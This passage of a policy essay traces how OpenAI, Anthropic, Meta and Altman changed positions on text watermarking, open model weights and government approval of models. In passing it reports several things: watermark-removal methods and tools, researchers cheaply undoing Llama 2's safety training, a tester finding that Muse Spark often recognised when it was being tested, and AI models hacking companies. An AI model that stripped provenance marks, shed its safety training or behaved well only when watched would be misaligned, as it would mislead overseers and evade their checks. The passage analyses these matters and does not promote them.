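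Even that loss of users is uncertain, because people often threaten to leave a product and then stay. But cautious managers could reasonably take the figure seriously. Willison concluded that, with several capable models available, watermarking one would put its maker at a disadvantage and do little to stop a determined cheat.

OpenAI gave other reasons in August 2024. It said its method survived local changes but not translation, rewriting by another model, or the insertion and removal of special characters, which made evasion "trivial". It also worried about unfair effects on people who write in English as a second language, and noted that even a low false positive rate would produce many mistakes across a very large number of texts. It was looking into signed metadata, which would avoid false positives, and prioritized images and audio, which it considered riskier than text.

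A watermark may be worth having even though people can evade it. Many people who pass off a model's work as their own do so to save effort, so a mark that takes effort to remove would still catch some of them.

A watermark could harm second-language writers even when the detector is right. A student might write an essay and then ask ChatGPT to polish it, and a teacher who detects ChatGPT's words might treat this as cheating. The watermark doesn't cause the detector to mistake a student's own plain English for a machine's. The risk of unfair accusations is a reason for care about who gets the detector and what they do with its results, but a weaker reason for not marking text at all.

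Aaronson says OpenAI's leaders worried "mostly about risks to the product", meaning that customers who disliked the idea would leave for a competitor. He wanted the watermark released, so he isn't neutral, but the survey in which OpenAI asked its users about this risk supports him. The objections about evasion and fairness were probably sincere too, but they applied just as much in October 2026, when OpenAI announced a text watermark after all. By then the law had changed and the watermark was still easy to remove, so competition better explains the delay.

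### Warnings about text watermarks

Aaronson himself gave one of the first warnings, and most of the later ones repeated it:

- In November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson acknowledged that someone could defeat his scheme by having another AI paraphrase the text.
- In November 2023 Boaz Barak and others argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark for generated content can withstand every attack.
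- In July 2024 Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *The AI Act’s AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep in the Quest*, cautioned that watermarking might not be feasible or effective for some types of media.
- In August 2024 OpenAI published its own list of ways to remove the mark.
- In May 2025 Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, predicted that companies would not keep up watermarking that cost them something unless a law or an institution compelled them.
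- In January 2026 Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, warned that paraphrasing defeats all text watermarks and that they work poorly on short passages. The study concentrated on images, audio and video instead.

Nemecek and colleagues also ran a small test of SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark. They generated five passages and had GPT-4o paraphrase and summarise each one. The detector found the mark in four of the five originals and in none of the ten rewritten versions. With so few passages, and with every score close to the cut-off, the test illustrates the problem but can't measure how common it is.

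Their prediction about incentives has held up better than most, with one exception. Google began watermarking text from its Gemini models in 2024, before any law required it. In a test on 20 million responses, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers similarly, according to the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. This is good evidence that the watermark didn't make the answers worse. It doesn't show how users would react to their AI use being detectable, since they rated only the answers.

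Google also limited access to the detector. Aaronson complained that Google had "heavily restricted" who could use it, though Mowshowitz described it as public. Nemecek and colleagues found that people had to apply for the settings used in Google's products. A company can avoid much of the commercial risk of a watermark if few people can check for it.

### The EU makes marking a duty

Aaronson had hoped that California would solve the problem by requiring every company to watermark its text at the same time. But California's law covers images, video and audio, not text, as the think tank CEPA notes. The United States has no federal requirement.

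Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, which covers text, requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026). The Act also requires visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest. CEPA describes an exception for content that a person has genuinely reviewed or edited.

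A voluntary code of practice, adopted on 10 June 2026, sets out specific measures for meeting these requirements. Once the Commission approves the code, a company that follows it will be presumed to comply with the law. Companies may use other methods, but they must then show that those methods comply.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The code has about 190 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Anthropic, but Meta declined to sign.

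The phrase "technically feasible" matters because nobody knows how to make a text watermark that survives a rewrite. The law therefore requires companies to use the best methods they can, which a determined user can still get around. A study for the European Commission (2026) compared the available techniques on accuracy, resistance to editing, reliability, ease of checking and compatibility between companies, and called them promising.

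### Anthropic marks Claude's text

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text, and it explained the method on 14 August. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Anthropic traced back to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Anthropic said it added the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, and it applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it to one region. The worldwide use therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic would have watermarked text without the law.

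By early December the mark covered all nineteen models listed in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, including several from before August. Six of the older ones may not carry it reliably when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words.

Many users were furious. John Gruber (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that a writing tool must not give up any clarity or quality to embed clues about the text's origin. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objected that AI companies treat words as interchangeable.

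Claude was already choosing at random among likely words, so the watermark had no single original answer to damage. Gruber had assumed that the model has a best version of each answer and that the watermark moves it away from that version. Aaronson answered him bluntly on this point, and the bus example shows why Aaronson was right about schemes like his own. Gruber's complaint would be fairer against watermarks that raise the probability of a secret set of words, because those do change what the model tends to write. A commenter on Aaronson's blog suggested that Gruber had learned about watermarking from an article that demonstrated one of these.

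A better objection is that the mark also covers text whose ideas came entirely from a person. Claude marks the words it chooses, even when translating, so someone who writes an article in Portuguese and has Claude put it into English will publish marked text. Anthropic concedes that a detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect. Still, The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the mark covers proofread text that the Act exempts, and complained that Anthropic had published no rates of false positives or false negatives. Without those rates, a teacher can't know how much to trust a result.

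Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) put the complaint about stigma in its title. That stigma depends on readers treating any use of AI as shameful, which the people most upset about the watermark seem to expect.

A free tool for removing the watermark appeared within 24 hours, according to MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?*. According to CREATe, a copyright research centre, the developer Guillaume Meyer also released a removal tool, saying that he disliked how Claude does its watermarking and did not want to help fraudsters.

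Mowshowitz, who defended the watermark, thought its most serious problem was that people could remove it. A cheat who strips the mark can point to the clean result as proof of innocence, and may end up better off than if no detector existed. He expected few people to bother. Anyone can already run their text through Pangram, a detector that relies on style, and revise it until it passes, but in his experience almost all cheats skip this step and get caught. However, he would not have noticed the cheats who revised successfully.

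### OpenAI's partial return

OpenAI supported the EU code in June 2026 and said it had helped develop it. But Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI's watermarking still dealt mainly with images and audio in August.

That changed on 5 October, when OpenAI published *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. OpenAI said it would add a text watermark called textGrain to eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers who build on its models can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI also plans to release the technology as open source.

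*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes test results that OpenAI published. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of passages twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which leaves less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

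These figures are lower than the 99.9% from 2024, but that figure assumed enough text and had no published false positive rate. They are also lower than in the worked example above, where every word was an even choice between two options. Real sentences contain many words that the model could hardly have avoided.

As with content filters, even a low error rate can affect many people. With a 1% false positive rate, the detector would flag about 90 of 9,000 essays written without ChatGPT. The users who feared false accusations in 2023 had reason to worry. A cautious university would want a much stricter threshold, but that would miss more watermarked essays.

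OpenAI limited the detector to researchers and expert organisations that apply for access, citing the risk of such errors. The tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and does not identify the user.

OpenAI has partly returned to the safeguard it shelved, adopting it in the one large market that requires it but declining to make it the default elsewhere. The company says the regional launch gives it room to learn from real use. That may be true, but a regional launch is also what one would expect if OpenAI still thinks marking its text loses it customers wherever rivals don't have to mark theirs.

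### Aaronson's view

Aaronson has not changed his mind. He was still promoting watermarks in January 2025, in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), months after OpenAI's reasons for withholding his watermark became public. In August 2026 he wrote that, to his surprise, watermarking was actually happening, and added, "Thanks, EU!" He conceded from the beginning that people could remove the mark. He now hopes that newer methods, which mark a passage's meaning rather than its exact words, will make removal harder, though they have no theoretical guarantee.

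Aaronson does object to how companies have carried out the idea. His academic colleagues have been begging him for a way to check students' essays, and in August he understood Anthropic to be promising a detector anyone could use. By December, Anthropic offered it only to some businesses and to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational institutions. On 2 December, Aaronson said he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

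Companies have both technical and commercial reasons to restrict access to their detectors. Anyone with unlimited access to a detector can keep editing a text and checking it until the mark disappears, so Young and colleagues recommended extra safeguards before a company opens one to the public. The code's next deadline, on 2 February 2027, concerns whether different companies' detectors work together, according to PPC Land.

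## Open model weights: OpenAI and Meta change sides more than once

Some early advocates saw publishing a model's weights as a safeguard because it lets outsiders examine powerful AI and keeps any one company from controlling it, even though anyone who has the weights can disable the model's watermark and filters. OpenAI began close to this view, abandoned it, and later readopted part of it. Meta championed it for years, then kept its best model closed, and partly returned to it in 2026.

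Executives usually call such models "open source", which overstates what they publish. Griffin and Wagner pointed out in *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* that users can download and alter one Meta model but don't get everything used to make it.

### The case for openness, premise by premise

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Combined with what OpenAI's founders said in 2015, it runs roughly as follows:

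1. Outsiders find faults that a developer misses or hides, and they find more of them if they have the weights.
2. A company or government that alone controls very powerful AI may abuse it.
3. Publishing weights spreads control, because a developer can't withdraw or secretly change a copy that someone else runs.
4. When everyone has similar models, the well-meaning majority can hold off the few who want to do harm.
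5. A world with open models is therefore safer than one in which a few companies keep theirs closed.

Good evidence supports the claim about inspection. Researchers could study how detoxifying GPT-2 affected different dialects because OpenAI had published the weights. By contrast, users couldn't measure the effect of Anthropic's hidden limit on Claude Fable 5. But nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code, and finding a fault does not repair the copies already in use.

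Publishing weights may not spread control very far. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that Meta trained its newest models in a gigawatt-scale data centre. Thousands of firms can adapt a published model, but very few could train its successor, so the rest still depend on someone else choosing to publish it. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) report a related complaint from Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that supports open-source AI. He said only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones.

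The claim that defenders will win is the most doubtful. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes Zuckerberg arguing that governments and institutions with more computing power could check bad actors who have less. More computing power helps if both sides are racing to do the same thing, but they often aren't. Suppose a hospital's software has 500 serious flaws, and AI gives its engineers a 99% chance of fixing each one. On average five flaws remain, and the chance that at least one remains is over 99%, which is all an attacker with the same AI needs to find. In biology the asymmetry could be worse, since making and distributing a vaccine takes months however much computing power a government has.

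### Weights cannot be recalled

If Anthropic finds that a filter on Fable is too loose, it can tighten the filter for every user at once. Meta can publish a corrected version of an open model, but the people who most want the faulty version will keep it.

They can also remove its protections. In October 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one graphics chip and less than $200. The largest model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. Developers can make such retraining harder by deleting dangerous material from the training data, since reviving a suppressed skill usually takes less work than teaching a missing one. Filters that run on a company's servers offer no protection once people run the model on their own hardware.

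The fact that released weights can't be recalled is a reason for care, but it doesn't show that every release is a mistake. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others argued that releases should be judged by marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, existing software and other models. By this standard, withholding a model achieves little when an equally good one can already be downloaded.

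Marginal risk is a reasonable test for one company's decision, but it works poorly for a whole industry because every company can point to the others. If each of twenty releases makes attackers 5% more capable than the one before, no single release looks reckless, yet together they make attackers about 2.7 times as capable.

### OpenAI from its founding to GPT-2

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It encouraged its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and said it would share any patents with the world. The announcement did not mention model weights, but co-founder Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that month that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor, which is nearly the same as the argument about defenders.

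In private, the founders already had an end to openness in mind. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, because it helped recruitment. OpenAI was then a new laboratory trying to hire researchers away from Google, so openness was useful as well as principled. OpenAI published the email in March 2024, during a dispute with Musk.

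OpenAI gave some public notice earlier. Its charter of April 2018 predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing.

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations, so at first it released only a version with 124 million parameters. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model on 5 November.

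Each delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. In surveys, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version, so releasing the full model added little to the risk that readers would be deceived. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. It had seen no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions, the only ones available outside a few partner organisations. By then two recent Brown University graduates had built and published their own copy of the full model, so withholding the original any longer would have protected very little.

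Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. A revenue motive would be hard to show because GPT-2 was not a product, although OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft that July. The staged release was a revision of OpenAI's openness, since it eventually released the full weights.

### Brundage's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-2

OpenAI gave a different account of this episode in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and that safety therefore required treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and preferred to learn by releasing systems one after another.

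Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and left OpenAI in October 2024, accused the company of rewriting history. He said none of the caution was based on expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, the same approach it now presented as new. He accepted that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but asked what evidence had shown beforehand that the caution was disproportionate.

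Brundage has the stronger argument. GPT-2 came out in four releases over nine months, with studies in between, which is a clear case of learning by gradual release. OpenAI also judged the decision by an outcome nobody knew at the time. Brundage worried that OpenAI was setting a standard under which anyone urging caution would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That standard would matter most for open weights, because released weights can't be recalled if evidence of danger emerges later. Later the same month, OpenAI announced that it would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

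### OpenAI closes its best models

In June 2020, OpenAI made GPT-3 available only through its own servers. It gave three reasons: selling access would pay for its research, most people couldn't afford to run so large a model, and it could respond to misuse if it kept control. The misuse reason is the argument from irreversibility. The financial reason was new, and it applied to every later model that people would pay for. OpenAI continued to publish the weights of some other models, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech.

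When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it also withheld the model's size and details of its training. Sutskever explained to The Verge why OpenAI no longer shared its research as it once had: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to be extraordinarily powerful, and that within a few years everyone would find this obvious.

Sutskever, an early advocate of openness, clearly reversed his position. It is less clear that he did so because he changed his mind, since he had written in an email seven years earlier that he expected OpenAI to become less open. RLHF's inventors, by contrast, published their plan for replacing it.

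The immediate cause was that OpenAI was ahead of its rivals that month and wanted to stay there. Sutskever said that many companies wanted to build what OpenAI had built, and that safety was not yet as salient a reason for secrecy as competition, though he expected that to change. His ranking of the reasons is believable because it did not make OpenAI look good.

### DeepSeek and the August 2025 models

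On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best released reasoning model. R1's licence let almost anyone use it commercially. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors asked whether American companies had overpaid for their lead.

On 31 January a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. He replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy wasn't the highest priority. In the same session he said OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in earlier years.

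Altman had led OpenAI throughout its closed period, so in his case the same person changed position. The company had also lost its most outspoken opponent of openness when Sutskever left in May 2024.

Altman made his remark eleven days after R1's release, so DeepSeek very likely prompted it. R1 also provided a respectable safety argument for releasing open weights, because another open model of similar ability would now add less risk. Altman didn't use that argument on Reddit and instead appealed to history's judgment, a reason that would have applied equally a month earlier.

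OpenAI took the danger more seriously as the release approached. In July 2025 Altman postponed the model for more safety tests, noting that the company couldn't pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI then trained a copy to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking, as a malicious user might, and checked whether it reached the "high" risk level in the company's safety policy. The copy didn't reach that level, and it added only a little to what other open models could already do in biology.

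OpenAI returned to releasing open weights on 5 August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model performed almost as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper reasoning models. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a more capable model, and did not release its weights.

OpenAI did not become a general defender of open models. When Chinese start-ups released strong open models in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic raised concerns with American regulators, according to a New York Times article republished by the Oman Observer as *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026).

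### Zuckerberg's promise and his second thoughts

In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that "open source AI will be safer than the alternatives". He also gave commercial reasons for publishing Llama, Meta's family of language models. Meta had resented competitors' power to limit what it could build, and its business wasn't selling access to models, so publishing Llama didn't undercut its revenue. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* reproduces both points. In a podcast interview that year, Zuckerberg said that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish, as Nolan (2025) recalled in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*.

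At the end of January 2025, he told investors that the news about DeepSeek had only confirmed his belief in open models, and that the world's open standard should be American. But DeepSeek's R1 had replaced Llama as the most discussed open model, and DeepSeek had used Llama as the base for two smaller models that it trained to imitate R1. Llama 4, released that April, drew a lukewarm reception and accusations that Meta had trained it on test questions, which a Meta executive denied.

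On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Asked that day whether his thinking had changed, he said it hadn't particularly, since Meta had never published everything. He then cited safety as one reason for caution. Another was that some models had become too big for most people to run, so publishing them might be "primarily helping competitors".

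A year earlier, Zuckerberg had dismissed this worry about competitors, arguing that no single model gave a lasting advantage. He had also said in 2024 that openness made AI safer, but he now gave safety as a reason to withhold some models. Meta had just spent heavily on a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, and it had more to lose by giving the results away.

### When Muse Spark came out, and what Meta opened

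The new group's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy and reported that Meta's shares rose 6%. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

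Meta first released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) bears that date and states that the model was available that day in the company's app. The New York Times article dates the debut to July 2026. That date probably comes from version 1.1, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* dates to 9 July, the month in which Meta began selling access.

| 2026 | Model | Weights |
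|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Undecided at launch |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, a version of 1.2 | Open |

Zuckerberg had thought that openness cost Meta nothing because the company did not sell access to its models. That reason no longer held once Meta began selling access. Meta's competitive position was also weak, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that Muse Spark 1.1 trailed the best Anthropic and OpenAI models on one coding measure. The New York Times article links the closed strategy to the fact that Meta had fallen behind.

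Meta returned to open weights on 10 August, when it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argued that "balance of power" is the foundation of safety. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing.

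He gave a practical reason for the timing, saying Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. That explains how Meta was able to publish again, but not its motive for doing so. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic, and described open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. Openness offered Meta a way to stand out from its American rivals and a patriotic argument for government support.

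Meta released the promised weights a little over nine weeks later. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two desktop Macs. The model is version 1.2, according to the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The licence has limited commercial terms, though many developers can use the model for free.

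By then Meta had better models to sell. It had launched Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*), and had unveiled the still stronger Muse Wonder three days before Muse Spark Open. Wang told Fried, "We're still committed to open source", but Meta wouldn't say whether that would extend to Muse Wonder.

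Meta's case is less clear-cut than OpenAI's. Unlike Sutskever, Zuckerberg never disowned open weights, so keeping Muse Spark closed was a lapse from his stated position. He did reverse his claim that opening the most powerful models was safer, though he denied doing so. Since August 2026 he has again supported openness in principle, and Meta has partly resumed releasing model weights.

### Dated warnings about open weights

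Most warnings concerned what people might do with the weights. A few concerned whether the companies would keep publishing them.

- On 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that openness would hand dangerous AI to careless and malicious people as readily as to good ones. Sutskever's email to Musk was part of an exchange about this essay.
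- In February 2018 Brundage and others recommended in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers consider limits on what they publish.
- In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg about the first Llama model, whose weights had leaked online within about a week of Meta's offering them to selected researchers.
- In September 2023 Elizabeth Seger and others argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would probably be too risky to publish, and proposed other ways to get the benefits of openness.
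- In July 2024 Time reported that many AI safety specialists blamed open models for harms such as deepfakes and feared much worse to come.
- On 30 July 2025 Engadget wrote that Zuckerberg seemed to be preparing for a future in which Meta's AI was much less open. Eight months later Muse Spark proved it right.
- In August 2026 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, answered Zuckerberg's new essay. He noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far more capable.

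### Whether the evidence about safety had changed

The GPT-2 release is the only one of these reversals in which evidence about the model clearly guided each step. OpenAI started with a specific fear, studied smaller versions of the model, and published the full version when the fear looked exaggerated.

OpenAI's later closure is harder to explain, because its models became more dangerous and more valuable at the same time, and either change would have given it a reason to keep them closed. The two companies' returns to openness are better evidence of which reason mattered. Models kept becoming more capable of harm, so a company guided mainly by danger should have grown more reluctant to publish them. OpenAI instead moved towards openness after DeepSeek's release. In July 2025, between Altman's remark and the release of the new open models, it began treating one of its closed products as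 highly capable in biology. Meta returned to open weights within days of news that its model had hacked another company.

OpenAI's test of a maliciously retrained copy provided new evidence, and the postponement suggests that a bad result could have stopped the release. But the test came months after OpenAI had decided to publish an open model, so it supports the judgment that these particular models were safe enough and can't explain why Altman already wanted one in January.

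Meta offered less justification. When Zuckerberg expressed caution in July 2025, he referred to risks from future systems and cited no new finding. In April 2026 Meta reported that Muse Spark was within safe margins "given its deployment context", which included protections on Meta's own servers. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. If a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, the result gives weaker assurance about how it will behave elsewhere. That matters more once the weights are released, because nobody can recall them.

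For Muse Spark Open, Meta added further safety training and reported that the model met its release thresholds. It did not say in the announcement whether it had tested the model after attempts to undo that training, as OpenAI had with its own model. Meta also provided tools for retraining the model. Zuckerberg has promised that an independent board will approve the safety criteria for Meta's releases and review whether models meet them, which could make later decisions depend more on evidence.

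Competition explains the timing of most of these reversals better than safety does. It also explains which models the companies released openly, although caution would also have favoured releasing the weaker ones. Muse Wonder would be a more revealing case, because Meta's claim to have caught up depends on the model it would be giving away.

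## Government approval of new models: OpenAI asks for it, opposes it, then asks for other binding rules

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a government that wants to stop a dangerous release has to act beforehand. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee for an agency that could do that. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", and in 2026 OpenAI began calling for binding national rules. Whether the company has returned to its first position depends on what those rules would require developers to do.

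### Four duties that people call regulation

| Duty | What the developer must do | Can it release a model that does badly? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Write its own plan for managing risks and make it public | Yes |
| Submit to tests | Let outsiders examine the model | Yes |
| Meet a set standard | Follow a rule that someone else wrote, such as a minimum level of security | Not legally, but any penalty comes afterwards |
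| Get permission | Wait until an authority says yes | No |

Rules enforced by penalties are easy to confuse with a requirement for government approval. Suppose a city fines restaurants that keep food above 5°C. A new restaurant can open tomorrow, and is fined only if an inspector catches it breaking the rule. If the city requires a licence instead, the restaurant can't open until an official grants one, even if the only reason for the delay is that the official is busy.

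One law can impose several of these duties. California's SB 53 mostly requires publication. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### Altman's request for a licensing agency in 2023

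Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, when Joe Biden was president and Democrats controlled the Senate. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. According to the record in Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, Altman named three:

1. an agency to license work on models above some level of capability, with the power to revoke a licence
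2. safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release
3. independent audits by outside experts

The licence is a form of permission, the pass mark is a standard, and the audits are tests. Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) added the publication of test results, so his statements together covered all or nearly all of the four duties.

Altman was firmer when questioned than in his prepared remarks. He wrote that the government "should consider" licensing or registration, and registration can mean little more than telling an agency that a model exists. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence, Altman answered that the company had been calling for this.

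He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licences were for the much more powerful systems to come, and he wanted lighter rules for small companies, researchers and open-source projects. He said computing power would be the easiest way to set the threshold, but he preferred to use capabilities, such as being able to help create novel biological agents.

### "Disastrous": the 2025 testimony

OpenAI was already resisting rules weaker than licensing before the Biden administration ended. In August 2024, it opposed California's SB 1047, which didn't require a licence but would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI argued that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government, which was compatible with wanting a national licensing agency.

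Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. Donald Trump was now president, Republicans controlled Congress, and Senator Ted Cruz chaired the hearing. Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's would be. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*).

The question was loaded, since few people would defend heavy-handed rules, and the EU's AI Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to get government permission before release. But Altman didn't say that he still favoured a lighter form of approval. Senator Brian Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it wasn't and that some policy was good, but that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works.

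In his explanation to Cruz, he said AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and he warned against uncompetitive rules on training data and against failing to build infrastructure or make chips in the United States. Only his last point bears directly on approval. He said that if rules prevent American companies from building the products people want, people will use someone else's.

That objection was already available in 2023, when Graham raised Chinese AI research at the first hearing and Altman answered that controls needed to have global effect. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made the competition harder to ignore. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed to the change of party in power. Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

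This is a reversal, because the same person supported required approval in 2023 and opposed it in 2025, and the licence had been the first item on his list. He meant it for future systems, but that doesn't make his positions consistent, because those systems were two years closer by 2025. In July 2025, two months after the second hearing, OpenAI began treating one of its products as highly capable in biology, the field of one of his examples.

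### A voluntary order and a delayed model

The Trump administration first removed Biden's rules on safety reviews for frontier models, as Semafor recalled, but later became more interventionist. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers to let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing licensing.

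Within weeks it had become hard to tell a request from a requirement. The Commerce Department used export controls that month to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disputed the decision but had to take the models offline, according to Fortune (2026). Then the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that this was the first time a US administration had made such a request before a launch.

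OpenAI complied with the limits but objected to them. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, it said they kept its best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems, and called its compliance a short-term step towards a wider release. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions and that the model would be available the next day. A White House official denied that anyone had approved it, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

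The official was right about the order. But a company that has just seen a rival lose two products to export controls will think carefully before refusing a request from the same government. For about two weeks, OpenAI was under something close to a licensing system, without the published criteria or deadlines that a law could have provided.

### Mandatory tests without a veto

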